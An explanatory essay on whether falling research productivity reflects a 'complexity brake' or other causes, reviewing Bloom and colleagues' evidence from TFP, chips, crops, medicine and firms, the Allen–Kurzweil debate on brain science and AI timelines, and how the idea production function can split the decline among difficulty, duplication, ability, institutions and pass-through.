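# Declining research productivity: can the measures tell a complexity brake from other causes?

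## What research productivity and a complexity brake are

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a given amount of research effort yields. Economists study it because the number of researchers in rich economies has multiplied since the middle of the twentieth century, while economic growth has not risen with it. If researchers produce the ideas that make economies grow, many more researchers should have produced faster growth, so each one seems to contribute less on average than before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report this pattern everywhere they looked, in products, firms and industries.

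Economists disagree about the cause. One possible explanation comes from outside economics. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that science slows down as it goes deeper, because the more closely scientists study something, the more complicated it turns out to be. They called this the complexity brake.

### How economists measure research productivity

The usual measure of progress for a whole economy is total factor productivity, or TFP. TFP growth is the growth in output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of extra labour and extra capital, such as machines and buildings. They usually attribute this remainder to better ideas, such as a new industrial process or a better seed. Because it is a remainder, it also includes any error in measuring output, labour or capital. For a single product, researchers can use a more direct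 measure, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip.

Research effort is hard to count because laboratories buy equipment as well as hire people, and a senior scientist costs more than an assistant. Economists therefore often divide total research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This gives the number of effective researchers, or how many skilled people the budget could have hired. It also removes any rise in spending that only reflects higher pay.

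Research productivity is the growth rate of the chosen measure of progress divided by the number of effective researchers. Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on research when a skilled worker earns $100,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 100,000 effective researchers. If TFP grows by 2% a year, research productivity is 2% per 100,000 researchers. Thirty-five years later, the country spends $80 billion a year, a skilled worker earns $200,000, and TFP still grows by 2% a year. The country now has 400,000 effective researchers, so its research productivity has fallen to 0.5% per 100,000, a quarter of what it was.

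The size of that fall depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions why that should be the benchmark. In the example, 35 years of 2% growth doubles TFP, say from 100 to 200, so the same 2% grows from 2 points a year to 4. Measured in points, every 100,000 researchers added 2 a year at the start and 1 a year at the end, so their productivity halved. Part of the decline therefore comes from expecting researchers to enlarge a growing total by the same proportion every year. There is still a good case for percentages, since economists are trying to explain proportional growth, but "ideas are getting harder to find" is a claim about progress measured in a particular unit.

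### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves were responding to a forecast about artificial intelligence by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that technological progress is exponential, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. He expected a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, around 2045.

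Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, thought this much too early. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, breaks their case into premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. In outline:

1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware. Running existing programs more quickly is not enough.
2. There are three ways to get the software: understand the human brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
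3. Understanding the brain in time would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which is unlikely.
4. Duplicating a brain requires much of the same understanding, because a scan does not reveal how the parts behave.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely too, since AI research was far from that goal and did not appear to be improving exponentially.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

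The complexity brake supports the third and fifth premises. Allen and Greaves argue that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need "more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it and must keep extending their theories in more complex ways. Their main example is the brain. They write that evolution and the environment have refined each of its circuits individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular rows. The closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find. Allen and Greaves add that discovery is irregular, with long stretches of slow laboratory work between unpredictable breakthroughs.

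For the fourth premise, they use an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. To simulate a bird's flight, a programmer would need not only a complete diagram of its anatomy but also knowledge of how everything works together.

Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, extends the idea to cancer, to other diseases with both genetic and environmental causes, and to macroeconomics. In his version, a field can advance quickly for a long time before the brake takes hold. One reader replied to Kling that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. This is a fair objection to the general claim, because a good theory can replace many separate facts. Allen and Greaves give reasons to doubt that such theories will arrive on schedule, but no reason to think they will stop arriving.

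The essay also gives no comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI, which it would need to show that scientists will miss a particular date. AI Impacts points out that slow progress and a distant goal do not show this by themselves.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title the essay parodied. The more substantial points appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long extracts from both sides.

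Allen and Greaves objected that trends in technology are not physical laws and "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied with a comparison to thermodynamics, where the path of one gas particle is unpredictable but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He argued that single research projects are similarly unpredictable, yet the price and performance of computing follow a smooth path. In his account, when one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did when they could not be shrunk further, "research pressure" builds for the next.

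Kurzweil's other main argument is that the brain's design repeats itself on a huge scale. If every circuit were unique, describing the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome, which contains the design, is only about 800 million bytes, or 50 million after compression, according to figures that Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes from an earlier dispute. So little information can specify some 100 trillion connections only if the design is highly repetitive. Kurzweil accordingly describes the cortex as about a billion pattern-recognising units with massive redundancy. Someone who understood how one type of unit works would understand a great deal of the whole.

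This is a good argument against the claim that every circuit has its own separate design, but a much weaker one for the claim that the brain is easy to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet players have studied their consequences for centuries. Similarly, a short genome limits the length of the recipe for a brain, but finding out what the recipe produces may take far more work than its length suggests. Kurzweil accepts that experience and learning add significant information beyond what is in the genome. According to Skepticblog, he and the critic in that earlier dispute also agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone. Scientists have to examine the brain itself, and Allen and Greaves were worried about how much effort that takes.

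Kurzweil points out that chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate, but the complexity brake is a claim about the effort behind such results. Both claims can be true, and in computing they seem to be, since Bloom and colleagues find that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. What Kurzweil calls "research pressure" is what economists would call an increase in the effective number of researchers. A smooth curve of improvement is therefore weak evidence against a brake. Stronger evidence would be a field that kept up its pace for decades with no increase in effort, or a brain science in which results from one circuit applied to thousands of others. Allen and Greaves would have a stronger case if, after each advance in brain imaging, researchers needed longer training and more experiments to make the next advance of similar size.

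Developers have trained neural networks that write software and prove theorems without the detailed science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary for AI. Kurzweil had noted in his reply that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into the brain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* reverses the bird analogy. Engineers built aeroplanes without settling two objections that a sceptic could have raised: that birds flap while the machines have propellers and fixed wings, and that a diagram of bones and muscles is too coarse to model how a bird flies. Progress in AI therefore need not depend on brain science, but brain science, or any other science, could still slow down as it gets deeper.

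### Two claims inside the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" covers two obstacles. One is the knowledge burden: people must learn ever more before they reach the frontier of a field. The other, which can be called object complexity, is that the thing under study has so many interacting parts that scientists must run an enormous number of tests to understand it. *On the Limitations of Biological Knowledge* (Dougherty and Shmulevich, 2012) similarly separates the limits that come from mathematical complexity and experimental constraints from human limits.

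Christof Koch, then chief scientist at the brain institute that Allen funded, made the case for object complexity in *Modular Biological Complexity* (Koch, 2012). Living systems have large numbers of very different components that interact across scales from nanometres to metres. Koch argued that understanding these systems completely would mean probing a large fraction of those interactions, by experiment or computation.

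This is hard because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs. If larger groups can also have effects of their own, as *Beyond Element-Wise Interactions* argues for biological networks, there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible groups. Koch used the Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set of components into groups and is 115,975 for ten components. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar discusses the consequences in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch estimated that working through the interactions among the roughly two million neurons of the visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even allowing for improving technology.

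That is a worst case, because most of the combinations probably do nothing, although scientists do not know in advance which ones they can skip. Koch also saw modularity as a way to reduce the number of cases. If ten components fall into two self-contained modules of five, there are 52 ways to group the parts inside each module and 2 ways to group the modules, so 106 cases replace 115,975. Kurzweil's repeated pattern-recognisers would shrink the problem in a similar way. His disagreement with Allen and Greaves is therefore in large part about how far the brain divides into modules and how alike those modules are. Jogalekar thought some modularity likely but warned that the modules might be hard to define and might change over time.

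Both obstacles differ from depletion, also called fishing out, which is the idea that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A prospector in a worked-out goldfield needs no more training than the first arrivals did, and gold is no more complicated than it was, but each ounce takes longer to find. A researcher who could absorb a whole field overnight would escape the knowledge burden but would still face a worked-out field, or a cell with thousands of interacting proteins. Very cheap experiments would help researchers study the proteins but would not shorten anyone's education.

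### The idea production function

Economists connect research effort to progress with an equation called the idea production function. One version is:

Ȧ/A = δ (qS)^λ A^(−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by the level of TFP. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a year, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate.
- S is the number of effective researchers and q is their average ability. Together, qS is research effort adjusted for ability.
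- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises growth by only about 41%, because researchers repeat one another's work or crowd into the same problems.
- β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. If β is 0, a fixed research effort produces the same growth rate for ever. If β is 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate once the stock of ideas has doubled.
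- δ (delta) is a scale factor for everything else that affects how well effort turns into ideas, including the quality of research institutions.

In the earlier example, TFP doubled, the number of researchers quadrupled and growth stayed at 2%. If λ is 1 and neither q nor δ changed, β must be 2, because doubling A cut the yield of effort to a quarter and quadrupling effort offset that. In general, growth holds steady when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The country in the example needs about 4% more effective researchers every year to keep TFP growing at 2%. If it stopped adding them, growth would fall to 0.5% by the time TFP had doubled again. So ideas can become harder to find without slowing growth, as long as research effort grows fast enough.

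Some papers write the equation for Ȧ instead of Ȧ/A, with φ (phi), which equals 1 − β, as the exponent on A. This form helps with the objection about percentages because it gives the absolute additions to the stock of ideas. When β is between 0 and 1, a given effort adds more ideas as A grows, but they are a smaller percentage of the stock. When β is above 1, as in the example, the absolute additions shrink too.

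A positive β means that growth takes more effort as the stock of ideas rises, whatever the reason. Depletion, the knowledge burden and object complexity could each produce it, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers may duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow. Their average ability may have fallen as the profession expanded (researcher selection). Funding rules, career incentives, peer review and regulation may waste more effort than they used to (institutional drag). Pass-through may have weakened, meaning that ideas arrive as fast as before but firms and markets turn fewer of them into economic growth. Or statisticians may be missing some of the progress or miscounting the effort behind it.

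## What the growth figures show

Many economic models of growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a steady percentage rate. If so, a government that permanently enlarged its research workforce would permanently raise growth. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2017 working paper and a revised 2020 article. They used data on the whole US economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms to calculate how research productivity had changed in each.

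### The US economy

For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses average growth in total factor productivity in each decade since the 1930s. It measures research effort as US spending on "intellectual property products" divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Intellectual property products are a category in the national accounts that consists mostly of research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

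Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the years 2000 to 2014, an average of 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same interval to keep growth steady.

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. If TFP growth had not changed, the 23-fold rise in effort would have cut productivity to one twenty-third. The remaining factor of about 1.8 (41 divided by 23) comes from TFP growth slowing to a little over half its earlier rate. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7 entirely because effort rose.

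If research productivity had stayed constant, a growth rate of 1% a year in the 1930s would have risen to 23% by the 2000s. Ordinary errors in measuring total factor productivity (TFP) are too small to explain the gap between that rate and measured growth.

The effort figure is easier to question. It includes spending on software, which did not exist in the 1930s, so it rises faster than laboratory research did. It also leaves out foreign research, although American firms use foreign ideas. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the aggregate data could be better, but they think reasonable changes would leave the basic pattern intact.

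### Why the totals are not enough

Charles Jones, one of the four authors, had pointed out in 1995 that research effort was rising steeply while growth was not. Other economists replied that the totals could mislead, because a growing economy also makes more kinds of product. Suppose an economy makes 10 products, each with 100 researchers who improve it by 2% a year. Later it makes 40 products, each still with 100 researchers who improve it by 2% a year. The number of researchers has quadrupled while growth has stayed at 2%, so research productivity for the whole economy appears to have fallen by three quarters, even though the researchers on each product are as productive as before.

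Bloom and colleagues used case studies to test whether this had happened. If it had, research effort on a single product would be roughly constant.

Case studies can also mislead, because each technology might get harder to improve while inventors keep opening up new ones, as they did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Someone who studied only steam engines would see a decline and miss the progress elsewhere. National totals include that progress, since new technologies also add to TFP, so showing a general decline requires both kinds of evidence.

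The authors concede that the productivity of inventing new kinds of product could have been constant all along, if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products and the number inventing new kinds stayed the same. They think this unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which the number of researchers inventing new kinds of product would stay fixed as the population rises.

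### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and adjusting it for wages. This gives the 18-fold rise in effort mentioned earlier. Since they assumed constant growth, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

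Deciding which spending to count is difficult because companies such as IBM and Samsung do much besides making chips. Bloom and colleagues used each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors. Their narrowest count gives an 8-fold fall in research productivity, and their broadest gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. In the 2020 article, they also used TFP growth in the semiconductor industry in place of the transistor count. By that measure, research productivity fell between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011.

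The blog Nintil reworked these data to see whether one inefficient company could explain the decline. Intel spends far more on research than any other firm in the sample. Its spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processor scores on a common speed test rose sixfold, while Intel's rose by half.

The comparison makes AMD look better than it should, because the Taiwanese company TSMC now makes AMD's chips and pays for the manufacturing research. Nintil therefore left out both rivals and looked only at TSMC and the equipment suppliers, the firms that work on fitting more transistors into less space. Their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, or more than 10% a year, which is faster than in the paper's own figures for the longer period. Intel's troubles may have worsened the decline but did not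 cause it.

### Crop yields

Crops are a useful test because, unlike phones, they have hardly changed in 50 years. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the growth in harvest per acre for four American crops, after smoothing out swings due to weather. They measured effort by public and private research spending on each crop, again divided by the skilled wage. One version of the effort measure counts only research on improving seeds through breeding or genetic engineering. A broader version adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides.

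| Crop, 1969–2009 | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |

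Corn research became less productive because effort rose and yields grew more slowly. Cotton yields, by contrast, were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. On the broad count of research effort, this more than made up for the extra effort, making cotton the one crop whose research productivity rose. The results also depend heavily on which research is counted. Corn's research productivity fell by 9.9% a year on the narrow count and 6.2% on the broad one.

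In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, published on What's New Under the Sun, the economist Matt Clancy points out another irregularity. For long periods, cotton and wheat yields grew at a steady percentage rate while research effort on the two crops stayed roughly constant. A constant number of researchers can therefore sustain exponential growth in some fields for years.

Yields could also grow more slowly if farmers moved onto worse land. Bloom and colleagues reply that the acreage of some crops has shrunk, and that land quality would have had to fall implausibly fast to explain the results. They found the same pattern in data for individual states.

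### Cancer and heart disease

In medicine, the authors measured progress in years of life saved. They multiplied the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years a person loses by dying of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths, each person who dies of it loses 10 years of life, and its death rate falls by 5%, the gain is 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

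They did not convert this gain into a percentage. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so the normal pace of progress is a constant number of years per decade. The medical results therefore do not depend on expecting exponential growth.

Research spending is hard to divide by disease, so Bloom and colleagues counted publications in PubMed, a database of medical papers. For each disease, they counted all papers and, separately, only those on clinical trials.

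| Disease and period | Effort, all papers | Research productivity, all papers | Effort, clinical trials | Research productivity, clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | down 5.3-fold | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

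For all cancers, research productivity hardly changed when research effort is measured by the number of papers, but it fell almost fivefold when effort is measured by the number of trials. Neither count measures effort directly. For example, if doctors began to publish results they would once have left unpublished, the number of papers would rise without any extra research.

Productivity in cancer research also declined unevenly, rising from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it dropped. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. Bloom and colleagues take this as a sign that ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder.

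Drug approvals also show a partial recovery. Pharmaceutical companies' spending, adjusted for wages, rose ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s. New drug approvals per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but by 2014 they were down only fivefold.

### Firms

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" covers chips, crops and medicine partly because good data existed for them, so these cases might be unusual. As a check, it also uses the accounts of US companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015. It measures their progress by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, and their research effort by R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers.

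Among 469 firms followed over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, and sales growth per researcher fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity fell by 4.2% to 14.5% a year, depending on the measure and period. Individual firms varied widely. About 22% of those followed over two decades became more productive at research, and hardly any stayed the same.

This is the weakest of the evidence, since a company's sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Young companies also tend to grow faster than old ones, so a study that follows the same firms for 30 years will usually show growth slowing, regardless of their research. In the three-decade sample, research productivity fell by 11.1% a year while effort rose by 6.7% a year. Slower sales growth accounts for the remaining fall of more than 4% a year. Ageing could explain some of that slowdown, but not why the extra research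 failed to speed growth up.

The authors also left out decades in which a firm shrank, reasoning that innovation does not make firms shrink. When they put such firms back in and set their growth at 1%, the fall in research productivity was 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold.

Bloom and colleagues added census data on US manufacturers for the 2020 article. Among these firms, research productivity fell by 7.8% a year when they estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending by wages, and by 6% a year when they counted scientists directly. The decline is therefore not just a result of how they converted spending into researchers.

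### Objections to the measures

Alexey Guzey and Rischel argued in the title of a 2021 critique that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. Clancy summarises their case in an essay for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (2023). Their main objection to the case studies is that technology advances mostly through new categories of invention. For example, people built cars instead of breeding ever faster horses, and later used telephones and the internet to avoid travelling. Research on horses could therefore become hopeless even if research in general were not getting harder.

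Some of the data from Bloom and colleagues do allow for new categories. Years of life saved include the benefits of chemotherapy and any other new kind of treatment. A company's sales can also grow through either an entirely new product or a better version of an old one. But the firm data are a poor test of this because they include only companies that lasted into a second decade. A start-up that created a new industry and was sold after eight years would not appear.

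That leaves TFP as the only measure covering new inventions across the whole economy, and Guzey and Rischel reject it. Their objection has some merit, because TFP also changes for reasons unrelated to technology. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less.

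These influences could account for the slower growth, but slower growth was the smaller part of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. A critic who argues that research productivity stayed constant has to show that the true growth rate rose about as fast as research effort. This is Bloom and colleagues' main reply to complaints about measurement. Research effort in their data typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate would have to double as often.

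A constant error in measured growth would make little difference. Suppose official TFP growth fell from 2.7% to 1.5% a year, the 1.8-fold drop in the US data, but statisticians always missed one percentage point of growth. True growth would then have fallen from 3.7% to 2.5%, and research productivity would have fallen 34-fold instead of 41-fold.

This is a strong reply to the claim that statisticians overlook some of the benefits of new technology. It is weaker against the claim that TFP doesn't measure innovation at all, because a critic who believes that can reject any growth rate based on TFP. But Guzey and Rischel would then need another measure of progress, one that has sped up along with research spending.

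A more modest objection is that researchers now pursue goals the case studies leave out. Chip designers try to save energy as well as add transistors. Plant breeders work on resistance to drought and pests, which may save farmers money without raising yields in a normal year. Clancy accepts this but doubts it is enough to explain the decline. The share of corn research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for yield research to have stayed as productive as it was around 1970. For chips, the share of research devoted to fitting in more transistors would have had to drop from 100% to about 5%.

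Adjusting for duplicated research changes the size of the decline more than its direction. The main results set the duplication parameter λ at 1. When Bloom and colleagues lowered it to 0.75, the annual fall in research productivity shrank to about 4% for the US economy and 5.1% for chips. One weak result, for cancer research productivity measured by papers, changed from a decline to a slight rise.

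### Other countries and fields

In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), Boeing and Hünermund applied the firm-level method to Germany and China. For Germany, they used an official innovation survey from 1992 to 2017. Depending on the sample, research effort grew 1.5% to 4.9% a year and research productivity fell 2.4% to 7.8% a year. The average fall was 5.2% a year, close to the figure for the whole US economy. But firms join the survey voluntarily, and only 1,121 of the nearly 65,000 in the data had reported for long enough to give a result for sales. Larger firms with big research budgets account for most of the average decline.

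Boeing and Hünermund followed listed Chinese companies from 2001 to 2019 and found that research productivity fell by an average of 23.8% a year, halving about every three years. Chinese companies were increasing their research effort by more than 20% a year. To keep productivity constant, their growth rates would have had to rise just as quickly, and no large group of firms could have sustained that.

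In a policy brief, Boeing and Hünermund attribute the fall in China partly to the fading benefits of catching up. A company far behind the frontier can gain a great deal by adopting technology from abroad, but it gains less as it gets closer. They also blame government policy that directed research towards self-sufficiency and national security. When they compared only 2010–14 with 2015–19, the fall was 7.3% a year. The overall Chinese figure is therefore weak evidence of whether discovery is getting harder at the frontier, while the later figure is closer to the results for Germany and the United States.

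Their later OECD essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, acknowledges two limits of the method. A company may grow by taking customers from a competitor, which adds nothing to the economy as a whole. It may also benefit from research that other firms paid for. If those spillovers have weakened, a firm's own research will seem less productive even though its laboratory works as well as ever.

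Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019), as described in What's New Under the Sun, found more mixed results when they compared TFP growth with research effort between 1996 and 2015. Research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five countries, Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Within Japanese manufacturing, however, some industries improved, and the overall decline was too small to distinguish from chance. In information services, Germany's research productivity was higher in the second decade than in the first.

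Clancy also reports on a master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu (2020) about machine learning. Besiroglu counted the authors publishing in each area and compared them with progress on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. The number of researchers rose about tenfold without any visible acceleration in progress, so each contributed less on average. The count leaves out the growing use of computing power, so it probably understates the decline.

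### What the two sides agree on

Clancy reviewed the dispute and found considerable agreement about the data. Steady percentage gains in measures such as chip density and crop yields have generally required more and more research effort. There are exceptions, but several ended at least a decade ago.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress in percentages or in absolute amounts. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Nobody in the debate has counted ideas directly, and Clancy doubts that anyone knows how to.

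Clancy leaves the cause open. Further improvements may be harder to achieve, or the institutions that support research may be at fault, for example if companies have withdrawn from basic science or universities reward citations too heavily.

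## Why the same decline fits several causes

*Draft for comment*, an essay written for the website The Roots of Progress, points out that research productivity is a residual, like TFP, because it is growth divided by effort. It may therefore reflect several factors. Some may have nothing to do with laboratories, because an idea raises TFP only after companies put it to use.

A blog post, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel while gaining speed at the same rate. The car may need more fuel because gaining speed takes more fuel the faster it goes, because the engine is worn, or because the road has become rougher or started to climb. The driver cannot tell which from the fuel gauge and the speedometer alone.

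### Breaking the decline into parts

The idea production function, δ (qS)^λ A^(−β), gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas. Economists measure growth in output or TFP instead, so the equation needs one more term for pass-through, written θ (theta). If θ is 1, a 2% rise in the stock of ideas produces 2% growth. If θ is 0.5, the same rise produces 1%. Dividing growth by the number of effective researchers, S, gives:

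Research productivity = θ δ q^λ S^(λ−1) A^(−β)

When several quantities are multiplied together, their yearly percentage changes approximately add up, and an exponent multiplies the change in whatever it is attached to. If g stands for a yearly percentage change and P for measured research productivity, then:

g_P = g_θ + g_δ + λg_q − (1 − λ)g_S − βg_A + e

- g_θ is the change in pass-through, and g_δ is the change in the efficiency of research institutions.
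- λg_q is the effect of changes in researchers' average ability.
- (1 − λ)g_S is the loss from duplication, which is zero if λ is 1.
- βg_A is the loss from rising difficulty as the stock of ideas grows.
- e is the effect of errors in measuring growth or effort.

Economists have estimates of g_P and g_S, and a rough estimate of g_A if they treat TFP as the stock of ideas. One equation cannot determine the remaining six unknowns: the changes in pass-through, institutions and ability, the measurement error, and the values of λ and β.

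Bloom and colleagues get a value for β by setting λ to 1 and the other four unknowns to zero. They treat this as a benchmark and mention other explanations at the end of their 2017 paper. Established companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, or a fall in basic research may have made all other research less productive. Either would lower δ in the equation above, and a calculation that holds δ fixed would count the loss as difficulty.

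### Three ways to split the same fall

The table below splits the fall in US research productivity in three different ways. The totals are real averages. Research productivity fell 5.1% a year, while effort grew 4.3% and TFP, used here as a proxy for ideas, grew 1.5%. The splits are invented for illustration.

| Percentage points of the yearly fall | Difficulty only | Mixed causes | No difficulty |
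|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lower average ability | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weaker pass-through | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Less efficient institutions | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Rising difficulty | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Total | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Implied β | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

If difficulty explains everything, β is 5.1 divided by 1.5, or 3.4. In the mixed case, λ is 0.75, so duplication cancels a quarter of the 4.3% growth in effort, or about 1.1 points. Average ability falls by 1.2% a year, which accounts for 0.9 points because λ applies to ability as well. Pass-through weakens by 1% a year, which accounts for another point. That leaves 2.1 of the 5.1 points for difficulty, and dividing by 1.5 gives a β of 1.4. In the last column, worsening institutions account for those 2.1 points, and ideas are not getting harder to find.

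All three columns fit the data equally well, but they are not equally plausible. A 41-fold fall at 5.1% a year takes about 73 years. In the last column, institutions become almost five times less efficient over that time, average ability falls to about 40% of its starting level, and pass-through halves. Anyone who attributes none of the fall to difficulty has to defend changes of roughly that size. The first column also assumes a large effect, since with a β of 3.4, each doubling of TFP cuts the growth from a given research effort to less than a tenth of what it was.

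In the mixed case, weaker pass-through also means that TFP no longer tracks the stock of ideas, which must have grown faster. Suppose θ was 1 in the 1930s and then fell by 1% a year. Ideas would have grown by about 2.1% a year instead of 1.5%, and β would be about 1 instead of 1.4. An error about pass-through therefore affects the estimate of difficulty twice, because it changes both the size of the fall left to explain and the growth in ideas used to explain it.

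Duplication and difficulty are especially hard to tell apart. With everything else at zero, β, the measure of difficulty, is 3.4 if λ is 1, 2.7 if λ is 0.75, and 2.0 if λ is 0.5. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on the right value of λ. They note that the economist Michael Kremer considered a value above 1, because researchers may help one another more than they hinder one another. β would then have to be greater than 3.4.

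Long-run trends make it hard to separate crowding, where researchers duplicate each other's work, from rising difficulty, because research effort and the stock of ideas have both grown for decades. A sudden jump in effort would be more informative. Crowding should reduce output per researcher at once, while any increase in difficulty should appear only later, as the stock of ideas grows. But Bloom and colleagues point out that crowding may be worse when research doubles in a single year than when it doubles over a generation. An estimate from a sudden expansion could therefore exaggerate how much duplication matters in the long run.

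### What the count of effort already includes

Research spending figures may also partly account for lower ability among researchers already. Bloom and colleagues argue that spending gives less weight to less talented researchers because they earn less. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 people at $200,000 each and then hires 100 weaker researchers at $100,000 each. Its headcount doubles, but its payroll rises by only half. If pay tracks ability closely, dividing spending by a standard wage already corrects for the weaker recruits, and subtracting a separate ability term would count the same loss twice.

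The correction depends on having the right standard wage. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the college graduates whose earnings they use may have become less talented on average as more people went to college. If so, the wage for a given level of ability rose faster than their figure, and research effort grew more slowly than they estimate. They got similar results using GDP per person instead of the graduate wage. So only the part of any fall in ability that pay doesn't reflect belongs in the ability term.

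*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) adjusts research spending for consumer prices instead of wages. If researchers earn more because they have become more skilled, this method counts the extra pay as extra research effort, whereas dividing spending by the skilled wage removes it. The two methods can therefore give different growth rates for research effort from the same budgets.

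Timing is another source of error. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that can lose its value but may raise productivity for many years. A given year's growth may therefore come largely from work done long before.

A fixed delay would not change the trend much if effort had always grown at the same rate. With a 20-year delay, the number of researchers to use would be less than half the current number, but that would be equally true at the start and end of the period. The delay matters more if it has lengthened or if research spending has recently sped up. Loss of knowledge is a harder problem. If a new pest overcomes a crop's resistance, breeders must do new work just to maintain yields. As the stock of useful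 knowledge grows, so does the amount that needs replacing, and more researchers may have to work on replacing it. The result would look like a higher β even if new discoveries had not become harder to make.

### A steep fall need not mean strong difficulty

How fast research productivity falls and how quickly ideas get harder to find are different things. If difficulty is the only cause, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in ideas. A field can therefore have a steep fall and a low β if it is advancing quickly. These are the values that Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2017, using the broader count of crop research:

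| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Wheat | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Cotton | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Listed firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, by sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 |

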